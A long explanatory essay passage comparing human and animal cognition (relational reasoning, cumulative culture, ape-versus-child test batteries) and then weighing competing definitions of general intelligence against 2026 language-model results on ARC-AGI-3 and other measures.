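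Even an apparent failure to understand tools can have several explanations. In one experiment with a trap in a tube, three of seven chimpanzees learned as adults to keep the food away from the hole, but none behaved differently when the experimenters turned the tube so that the hole was on top and harmless. Penn and colleagues take this as evidence that the chimpanzees did not understand why the hole mattered. But the chimpanzees lost nothing by avoiding a harmless hole, and Francisco Silva and colleagues found in 2005 that human adults often avoid one too.

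Penn and colleagues consider relational reasoning necessary for the other human abilities, but not sufficient. They think language, social understanding and complex causal reasoning each involve further specialisations. This makes their hypothesis more believable, but each specialisation then needs its own explanation.

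## Explaining the human difference by culture

Information capacity, relational reasoning and memory for order are abilities of individual minds. Another explanation is that people get much of their ability from each other. A ten-year-old can work out 347 × 26 on paper, which would have been a chore for a scholar in ancient Rome. The child can do this because she has learned a way of writing numbers that took other people centuries to develop and spread, not because she is cleverer than the scholar. On this view, much of what looks like individual brilliance is knowledge passed down from other people, and a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of the mental skills that distinguish humans from apes.

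### How knowledge accumulates

Laland and Seed's *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (2021) reports that chimpanzees have about 20 types of tool and sometimes use as many as five for one job. But a collection of separate inventions is not cumulative culture, in which a group keeps improvements and builds on them. *Chimpanzees' behavioral flexibility, social tolerance, and use of tool-composites* calls this process ratcheting, after the device that lets a wheel turn only one way.

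A ratchet needs faithful copying. Suppose a technique has $n$ steps, a learner gets each step right with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins the result. The learner acquires the technique with probability $p^n$. At 90% accuracy per step, a three-step technique survives 73% of the time, but a 20-step technique survives only 12% of the time. Raising the accuracy to 99% lifts the second figure to 82%. More learners also help. If $N$ people copy independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

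$$1-(1-p^n)^N$$

If 20 people try to learn a 20-step technique, and each has a 90% chance of copying any given step correctly, there is a 93% chance that at least one of them learns the whole technique. Henrich used a similar argument in 2004 to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have lost some complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, though archaeologists dispute both the loss and its cause.

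Teaching can improve the accuracy of copying. Meerkats and some other animals teach, but *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* finds little evidence of explicit teaching in apes. Adult apes mostly tolerate young that watch them. People also over-imitate, copying steps that seem to do nothing. Skipping such steps is often more efficient, but it would be dangerous with bitter manioc, an Amazonian root crop that can release cyanide. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a cook who dropped the slower steps of the traditional recipe might see no harm for years.

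Finally, people combine the techniques they have kept. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs, and 20 make 190. Most pairs are useless, but a stone point tied to a stick makes a better spear than either part.

### Testing apes and children on the same tasks

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared this view with the idea that humans have greater general intelligence. Children should beat apes by about as much on physical problems as on social ones if general intelligence explains the difference, but should pull ahead on social problems first if they are specially equipped to learn from others.

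The team tested 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans in sanctuaries, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees' average age was 10 and the orangutans' was six. All took the 16-task battery that Pika's team later adapted for ravens. It lasted three to five hours in total. The ten physical tasks included keeping track of hidden food, comparing amounts and using a noise to work out where food was. The six social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

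| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Following gaze and reading intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

About two-thirds of the social gap between children and chimpanzees comes from copying, which was tested in only three trials. Without it, the gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. The tie on causes and tools also depends on one task with a single trial, in which 74% of chimpanzees but only 23% of children used a stick to get an out-of-reach reward. On the other three causal tasks, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans may specialise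 in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

The equal physical scores are also less of a problem for general intelligence than they seem, since the children had most of their development ahead of them. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* later found that monkeys did about as well as apes on much of the battery. Tasks that barely separate monkeys from apes might also miss a difference in general ability between apes and children. But the uneven pattern still needs explaining. Wobber (2014) followed development over time and also found that children and apes differed more in how their social skills developed than in how their physical skills did.

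### Human testers and human homes

Herrmann's study is one of the nine that Leavens and colleagues criticise for favouring children. Humans gave all the demonstrations and signals, and the children had lived with such signals since birth. Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer (2011), in *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments*, object that the study did not control for this. They compared apes raised with rich human communication to apes from more ordinary captive settings. The first group did better, especially at communication, and scored similarly to Herrmann's children. Apes raised with rich human communication are rare, so the comparison was small.

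Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies of these social tasks found no significant effect of using a human instead of another ape. Shyness is also an unlikely explanation, because the apes approached new people and objects more boldly than the children did. Losing a mother doesn't seem to have made the apes worse at social tasks either. In *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries*, 14 orphans did about as well on these tasks as 14 apes raised by their mothers. But neither group was raised like Russell's apes, so the comparison does not answer Russell's objection.

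Upbringing could explain much of the gap between apes and children in communication, but it explains less of the gap in copying. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (Kalan and Tennie, 2026) reviews follow-up experiments designed to meet the critics' objections. Apes still did not copy actions when the demonstrator was a trained ape or their own mother, and children tested behind bars still copied. Apes can learn to imitate, but they need special training. The evidence therefore supports a real difference in copying.

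### A puzzle box with three stages

A difference in copying should matter most when each solution builds on the last. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues tested this in groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchins, using the three-step puzzle box mentioned earlier. Sliding a door opened the first stage, pressing a button let the door slide further, and turning a dial let it slide further still, with a better reward at each stage.

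After 30 hours with the box, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and four more had reached the second. No capuchin reached the third stage in 53 hours. The three- and four-year-old children had only two and a half hours, but five of the eight groups had at least two children who reached the third stage.

The children copied each other, explained what to do and gave away some of their rewards. The researchers saw none of this in the other species. Children who received more of this help tended to get further, but the researchers did not control who helped whom, so the result doesn't prove that the help caused the success. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* considers whether teaching is a cause or a consequence of cumulative culture, and teaching could be both.

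Chimpanzees may also fail to improve their techniques because they stick with what works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees learned a laborious way to get a token out of a box and then watched a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Few switched until the experimenters made the old method much less efficient. Then most of those that had seen the new method switched, and later the majority combined parts of what they had learned. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022), 167 children aged three to five faced a similar choice. Most adopted the better method without such pressure, though many went back to the old one at least once. The chimpanzees apparently had some of the ability that cumulative culture requires but were less inclined than the children to use it.

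### Animals that learn what they could not invent

Many researchers thought that only humans could learn things from others that they could not have invented alone. Two experiments published in 2024 cast doubt on this.

Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary, 66 animals in all, a box that dispensed peanuts. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball in and close the drawer. None of them worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the technique.

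Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a task in which they had to push aside a blue tab before they could push a red one and reach sugar water. Bees without a demonstrator did not solve it in up to 24 days. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily adding a reward after the first step. Yet five of 15 bees that foraged alongside a demonstrator learned both steps without ever getting a reward for the first.

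In both experiments, humans supplied the invention, and the animals did not improve it. Kalan and Tennie note that researchers still disagree about whether apes spontaneously copy know-how. A chimpanzee might learn from a demonstrator only that the ball and drawer matter, and then work out the rest. Even so, social learning evidently helped both species do what they had not managed alone.

Other experiments come closer to showing a ratchet. In 2017 Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro flew homing pigeons in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one. Over several replacements, the routes became more direct than those of single birds or unchanging pairs. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* lists similar claims about New Caledonian crows, baboons, macaques, bighorn sheep and moose. Christophe Boesch argued that wild chimpanzees' techniques for cracking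 nuts and extracting honey also accumulated, but *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* notes that researchers have inferred this history rather than observed it. If accumulation is this widespread, it may not need special mental abilities. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* raises the possibility that it results from passing behaviour on.

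Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in 2024 that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, not because it is cumulative. Animal traditions can also build up and last, but they seem to reach a point where they can't improve further. A pigeon's route, for instance, cannot get shorter than a straight line. Morgan and Feldman suggest that human culture can keep developing because people can imagine long sequences of actions with goals nested inside other goals.

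This fits the animal evidence well, but it makes culture depend on an ability of individual minds, much like the ability to form nested structures that some theorists already considered uniquely human. The archaeological record also complicates the explanation, because ancient humans made broadly similar handaxes for more than a million years. Either human culture became open-ended late, or it can be open-ended for a very long time without showing it.

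### Improving a wheel without understanding it

If culture explains much of the difference between humans and other animals, a technology should be able to improve even when nobody understands it. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a track. Fourteen chains of five volunteers tried to make the wheel faster by moving four weights along its spokes. Each person had five attempts, and the next person in the chain saw the last two arrangements and the wheel's speed with each.

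The wheels became faster along the chains. The volunteers also had to predict which of two wheels would be faster, and people at the end of a chain did no better than people at the start. A wheel is faster if its weights are near the hub, which makes it easier to spin, and if its centre of mass is in the right place, which gives it a better start. In another 14 chains, people could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels were no faster. The theories tended to cover only one of the two effects, and people who inherited such a theory explored less and understood the other effect worse.

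However, François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment in 2021 and found that understanding did improve along with the wheel, so it is uncertain how often people improve a device without learning how it works. The wheel was also unusually easy to improve without understanding, because moving a weight slightly usually changes the speed slightly. Many of the small changes someone could make to a bow or a boat would make it useless, and people may need some understanding to avoid them.

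### Stranded explorers

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argued in 2011 that humans live in a "cultural niche". People survive in so many habitats, on their account, because groups gradually accumulate local knowledge, often without understanding why it works, and no individual is clever enough to do without it. Steven Pinker had argued in 2010 for a "cognitive niche", in which people reason about cause and effect and can invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within one lifetime, while plants and animals need many generations to evolve new defences. He thinks language and cooperation evolved alongside this ability because people can share know-how without losing it. Both sides expect people to inherit knowledge, but they disagree about how much of it came from people who understood what they were doing.

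Supporters of the cultural niche hypothesis often cite explorers who died where local people thrived. In 1846 ice trapped John Franklin's two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. The 105 men still alive in 1848 abandoned the ships, and all of them died. The Netsilik Inuit survived in the same region by wearing caribou skins, building snow houses, burning animal fat in lamps and catching seals at their breathing holes. Roald Amundsen later spent two winters on the island, learned from the Netsilik and did well.

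In Australia in 1861, the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people had plenty to eat. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, but probably did not prepare it the way the Yandruwandha did to make it safe. Burke and Wills died, and King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

These cases make it hard to believe that intelligence alone lets people live anywhere, but they are poor experiments. Franklin's men were ill, and there were far too many of them for land that supported small bands of hunters. Burke and Wills were exhausted before they started living on nardoo. Pinker could also reply that a few desperate months were too short for reasoning to work, and that the ancestors of the Netsilik may have understood each improvement they made. The deaths show that the explorers lacked knowledge that the Netsilik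 and Yandruwandha had, but not how those peoples had acquired it.

### Culture and an unusual learner

Amundsen could learn from the Netsilik, but a chimpanzee living with them would not have learned to build a snow house. Some of the human difference must therefore be biological, because culture only helps a learner who can absorb it. Laland and Seed report that apes raised by humans do better on tests than other apes but still differ clearly from humans.

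Researchers disagree about how much of the human difference culture explains. *Culture and the development of human cognition* contrasts Michael Tomasello, who thinks humans evolved special adaptations for life in a cultural group, with Cecilia Heyes, who thinks culture itself produced more of the difference. Heyes's clearest example is reading. People develop specific brain circuits for it as they learn, although writing is far too recent for them to have evolved a special ability to read. Laland and Seed accept the example but point out that reading reuses older circuits, including those for speech.

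They answer that no single trait had to come first, because the traits reinforced one another. Sharing attention with adults helps a child learn words, and words help the child use tools and understand other people. Over generations, people create new symbols and practices that change how later children think. Over evolutionary time, shared skills gave human ancestors access to rich foods that were hard to obtain. The food supported larger brains, and longer lives gave people more time to master the skills and benefit from them. The first learners therefore needed to be only slightly better than other apes at getting something useful from their companions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes cultural theories as holding that differences of degree make culture possible, and that culture then produces differences in kind.

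This is a plausible way out of the circle, but it doesn't explain why the process accelerated only in human ancestors. Chimpanzees and capuchins also use tools and learn from each other. Laland and Seed suggest that shared attention and language may have been "game changers", which brings back some of the special abilities their theory was supposed to make unnecessary. The theory also needs to predict how much a change in one trait would affect the others.

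A new sign language in Nicaragua let researchers observe one of these effects. Deaf children began to create it when schools brought them together in the late 1970s, and younger pupils made it richer. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that adults who had learned the early version used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. They also did poorly on a test of understanding false beliefs that required little language. Over the next two years, some of them learned more of these signs, and their test results improved. The study was small, but the participants were already adults and had spent their lives among other people, so ordinary growing up is unlikely to explain the improvement.

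## Language models judged by competing definitions of general intelligence

A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of human writing. It therefore absorbs much of what people have accumulated through culture without growing up among them. Companies then train it further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. In 2026 some researchers argued that the best language models were already generally intelligent, while others disagreed or thought the question had no single answer.

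Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as how well a model plays a game it has never seen, but much of it comes from definitions. A model can have broad skills but learn new ones slowly, or learn new games quickly but do badly on parts of a test designed for people.

### A score across every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent can be a person, an animal or a program. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. Legg and Hutter use rewards for the same reason that animal researchers do, which is that they cannot assume the agent will understand instructions. They give an agent $\pi$ the score

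$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. For example, a string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.

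Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10, although a more complicated formula also fits these numbers and gives 58 next. Giving simple environments more weight favours agents that make the simpler guess.

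The formula gives sensible results for some simple cases. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which has little weight in the formula. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best ones would score higher.

But the ranking of two agents can depend on how we measure complexity. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A has an expected reward of 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B has 0.5 and 0.9.

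| Complexity of the two environments | Weights | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits and 5 bits | 1/8 and 1/32 | 0.119 | 0.091 |
| 5 bits and 3 bits | 1/32 and 1/8 | 0.053 | 0.128 |

Neither agent has changed, but A is more intelligent in the first row and B in the second. This can happen because the length of a program depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language. A maze that takes a few symbols to describe in one language may take many in another. The lengths in two languages can differ by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program can translate one language into the other. That limit makes the choice of language harmless for many purposes in mathematics, but two bits were enough to reverse the ranking here, and 20 bits would change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

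Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the choice can matter a great deal when the machine is less simple. They chose a behaviour and gave most of the weight to an environment in which an agent that departs from that behaviour never receives a reward again. If the chosen behaviour is to do nothing, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score. A theoretical agent that is perfect on one machine can get close to the lowest possible score on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

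They also say that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, so a defender of the measure could exclude them, but nobody has found an accepted rule for deciding which machines are natural. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly argues that the right choice of machine can let almost any single environment determine an agent's score. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that this flexibility may be useful, because there may be many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wanted to measure intelligence at chess, for example, could choose a machine on which chess-like environments are easy to program. That seems reasonable, but it would not produce a single score for general intelligence.

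The weights cause another problem for judging language models. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about 12 characters of ordinary text, and describing an environment in which the agent has to discuss a novel or diagnose a patient would presumably take far more. A language model could therefore be excellent at most of what people use it for and barely raise its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to measure performance across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them.

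No program can compute $K$ for every environment either. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to get round this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but admitted that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward. So the formula defines breadth precisely, but we can't use it to tell whether a language model has more of it than a person, or a crow more than a dog. Legg and Hutter were not even sure that humans would score very highly, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

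### Learning an unfamiliar game

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how many skills it has. If one player needs a hundred games to become good at chess and another needs a million to become equally good, the first learns more efficiently. Chollet also wanted to account for what a system already knew and how much it had practised, because a developer can increase a system's skill by giving it more training data. His definition is close to breadth of learning. Beth, who studied a map of her new town, would do better under it than Alice, who memorised her routes.

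Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests based on this idea. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation's latest test consists of games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning, so they have to find out by trying things. The games rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals, and use no words, numbers or cultural symbols.

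The scores need some care. For each level of a game, the Foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. If a person needed 10 actions and a model 100, the model gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. A model that completed only the first level of each game, with four times as many actions as a person, would therefore score

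$$\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^2 \times \frac{1}{15} \approx 0.4\%$$

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37%, and the Foundation's revised paper from April gives 0.50%. Such scores don't mean that a model could do nothing. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, not that a typical person can complete them all.

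Scores also depend on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only what it writes down. Under a provider adapter, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. The results for the two harnesses come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and, for December, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

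| Model | Official or standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (launch of the test, revised score) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | – | 100% |

The last figure comes from a news report, and at 99.9% there was almost nothing left to gain. The more important change came between March and September, when the best score under the standard harness rose from near zero to about 63%.

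### What the two harnesses measure

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many news stories did, including one by TNW. The two scores come from different harnesses. OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness made its models look worse than they were. According to The Decoder, that harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company kept the reasoning and condensed old material.

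For Astra, keeping its earlier work mattered more than reasoning effort. It scored 96.7% under the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% under the standard harness at its highest effort.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it is the same for every company and a future AGI should be able to cope with it. It now publishes both scores. The choice of harness raises much the same problem as Macphail's contextual variables do in animals. Pigeons seemed unable to grasp the idea of matching until experimenters made them peck the sample 20 times. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move, apart from what she had written down, would probably do badly at these games too. The adapter lets Astra keep its own reasoning, so it seems closer to leaving an animal's memory intact than to giving the animal hints. The standard harness is better for comparing companies'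 models, but the adapter probably gives a better idea of what Astra can learn.

Astra also learned efficiently by the test's measure. With the adapter and its highest reasoning effort, it took fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Chollet's foundation had expected machines to remain less efficient than people even after they could complete the games.

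However, actions are only one of the resources a learner uses. That run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while the Foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried. More importantly, the action count leaves out everything Astra learned before its first move. A model trained on a large part of human writing, and possibly on many similar games, may need few actions because it already has a lot of relevant experience. The score therefore covers only part of what Chollet wanted to measure.

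Some evidence suggests that experience of this kind matters. In the older ARC tests, a Gemini model matched numbers to the right colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not explained which was which, so it had probably seen material from the tests in training. The Decoder also describes results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the rules of one familiar type of puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though his results cannot show what Anthropic, Claude's developer, used.

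A system can even score well without being broad at all. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), each entry had to run offline on one graphics chip for at most nine hours. An entry built for these games is unlikely to be much use for writing a contract. A high score is evidence of general ability only if nobody prepared the system for this kind of game.

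ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says only that the model "saturates" the test, which is true of its score with the adapter. The games in the test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. Astra has matched people at learning one kind of game, but to qualify as AGI under Chollet's definition, it would have to match them at learning any skill.

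### Testing a model like a person

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) counts a machine as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper divides human ability into ten areas, based on a widely used model from research on mental tests, and adapts tests designed for people. Each area is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 would count as AGI.

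GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in two areas and zero in a third, the long-term storage of new memories. A person who knew as much as GPT-5 could normally also remember what happened the day before. These scores are too old to describe the best models of 2026, but they illustrate how uneven a model's abilities can be.

The total depends on how much each area counts, just as Legg and Hutter's score depends on the reference machine. GPT-5 earned 57 of the 90 points available outside memory storage. If memory storage were worth 30% of the total and the other nine areas shared the rest equally, its score would fall from 57% to 44%. There is a good case for giving memory storage this much weight if general intelligence means the capacity to learn in many domains, because a system that cannot retain what it learns has to start again each time.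 Someone who only wanted answers to questions might reasonably give it less.

Requiring full marks avoids some of this problem, because an AI with 100% in every area passes whatever the weights are, but it also makes the standard very strict. The human model includes processing sounds, so a deaf professor might fail to reach 100%, and nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for specifying exactly whom machines are compared with, but notes that it leaves open whether a model qualifies if it can do things only when someone prompts it.

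### Common factors in benchmark scores

Researchers can look for a common factor in models' scores, as psychologists do with g in people, instead of adding the scores up. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that people who argue about general intelligence in AI often judge models by their results on a set of benchmarks but have largely ignored the research on human intelligence tests. If the models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at coding, law and biology, a factor analysis will produce something like g.

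Such a factor would be easy to misread. New models usually have more computing power and better training than old ones, so they tend to do better at almost everything. Suppose four-fifths of the variation on each benchmark comes from how recent the models are, and the rest is specific to that benchmark. Any two benchmarks will then correlate at 0.8. With ten of them, the formula for the first principal component gives

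$$\frac{1 + 9 \times 0.8}{10} = 0.82$$

The factor would account for 82% of the variation, about twice the usual figure for g in people. But among models released at the same time, the correlation would be zero. The factor would measure progress in the industry, much as a factor found in a mixed group of toddlers and adults would mostly measure age.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing models of similar age and size, but a common factor would not show how broad any one model's abilities are. Ten chess programs of different strengths would probably rank in much the same order on ten sets of chess problems. Their scores would then have a strong common factor, even though the programs had no ability outside chess.

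### Whether current models qualify

In early February 2026, *Nature* published a commentary by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, arguing that AGI had already arrived. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their main arguments along with philosophers' replies. Chen and his co-authors take general intelligence to mean the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They accept that there is no sharp threshold, but think we should judge a machine as we judge other people, by conversation and problem solving. They say we already accept much weaker evidence of general intelligence from humans than from machines.

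Chen and his co-authors wrote this about a month before ARC-AGI-3 came out and the best models scored below 1% on it. Those scores would count against their claim if general intelligence required efficient learning, but they explicitly reject that requirement. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to master the game is as good a player as one who took a year. That is true, but the players' equal skill at chess is less helpful for predicting what else they could learn. If both had to take up surgery next, most people would expect the one who learned chess faster to do better. Chen and his co-authors make a good case that current models have a broad range of skills, but a much weaker one that the models have a human capacity to acquire new ones. Astra's results in September made the second claim more plausible, at least for games.

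In a comment on the article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that behaviour cannot define intelligence, because an enormous table of prepared answers could in principle pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He accepts that such a table would not fit in the visible universe, but thinks that knowledge of how a system works should affect what we infer from its behaviour. That is sensible, and comparative psychologists do the same when they ask whether a cat understands a latch or has merely learned which movement opens it. They try to settle such questions with unfamiliar problems that neither a table nor a habit could solve.

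Another commenter, Daniel Story, finds an inconsistency in the article. Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismiss it as bias in favour of humans when critics point out that humans also use their bodies. They could drop physical tasks from their definition, but would then need a reason for leaving out those tasks and not others.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think no list of tasks can solve this problem. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and say it becomes more general as the range of goals and environments grows. But goals and environments are countless, and there is no neutral way to divide them up or decide how much each counts. Two equally reasonable formulas could therefore rank the same systems in opposite orders. They also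 ask why humans should be the standard when apes presumably have general intelligence too.

On their view, AI is a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with mistakes hardly any human would make. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses, but octopuses, which have to find food and a mate as we do, are more familiar than AI. One absurd mistake therefore doesn't prove a model unintelligent, just as falling for an optical illusion doesn't prove a person unintelligent. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't show that a model can do the other things that people with such scores can usually do.

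This argument is convincing for close comparisons, but it doesn't make every ranking arbitrary. In the earlier example, an agent with an expected reward of 0.95 in both environments would beat A and B whatever the weights. Real minds seldom beat others at everything; a dog, for example, has a better sense of smell than its owner. But humans can learn so many more things than a goldfish that only a very contrived set of tasks would put the goldfish first. The comparison between Astra and a person is closer, so the choice of tasks can decide which is more general.

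Even the assumption that humans are generally intelligent is controversial. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said there is no such thing as general intelligence and that humans are highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that brains are extremely general because, given enough time, memory and data, they could in principle learn anything a computer can compute.

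LeCun supported his view by counting possible tasks. Suppose a task is to give the right yes-or-no answer to every combination of $n$ yes-or-no inputs. There are $2^n$ combinations, so an arbitrary task takes $2^n$ bits to describe. With 60 inputs, that is about $10^{18}$ bits. The brain has something like $10^{14}$ connections between neurons, so it could not store the answers to most such tasks even if every connection held a hundred bits. LeCun's own example used the optic nerve's fibres as the inputs, and there are about a million of them.

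His argument is correct, but nearly all of these tasks are random lists of answers, with no pattern that would let someone work out some answers from the others, so Legg and Hutter's formula gives them hardly any weight. Hassabis's argument has the opposite weakness of making generality too easy. A laptop with enough memory can also run any program, but it doesn't learn to do so by itself. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes a related point in his comment on Daily Nous, that a universal computer can imitate any other but is usually much slower, and may be less intelligent for that reason. Neither kind of universality explains why humans learn so much more than chimpanzees. LeCun himself said that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary.

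### What machines can show about animal minds

Language models have no companions, no childhood and no need to find food, so if they have broad ability, none of these is necessary for it. That would count against any theory that a broad mind requires a social life like a primate's. Octopuses already count against such theories, though less strongly. It wouldn't show that social life was unimportant in human evolution.

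The models also learned from text that people wrote, so they are a poor test of what a mind can do without culture. If anything, they fit the cultural explanation quite well, because they show how much a good learner can pick up from recorded knowledge. But their success with existing text doesn't explain how people came to know what they wrote down.

Language models give some support to the theory that humans differ from other animals mainly in having a greater information capacity. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the models improved on most benchmarks between 2019 and 2024 through more data and computing power, with no further change in their basic design. An increase in quantity can evidently produce new abilities, at least in machines. But more data and computing power were not enough for the first ARC test, which involves finding the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. Models began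 to do well on it only when they could adapt to a problem or reason step by step before answering. Cantlon and Piantadosi could regard those steps as extra working memory, while their opponents could call them a new way of thinking.

Astra provides a cleaner comparison because the same model played the same games with different amounts of memory, and no one can change an ape's memory so precisely. At its highest reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only its notes and 98.6% when it also kept its hidden reasoning. The result shows that a memory limit can hide an ability a mind already has, but not that more memory alone could have given the mind that ability, because Astra had learned about objects, relations and rules long before the test.

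Language models are less helpful for deciding between capacity and a special mechanism. Most use a design called the transformer, which repeatedly compares the items in a text with each other and keeps track of their order. A supporter of Penn and colleagues could say that the engineers built in a mechanism for relations, and a supporter of Ghirlanda and colleagues could say that they built in one for sequences. Because the models depend on text, it is also hard to tell whether language gave them a way to think or only a large supply of human knowledge.

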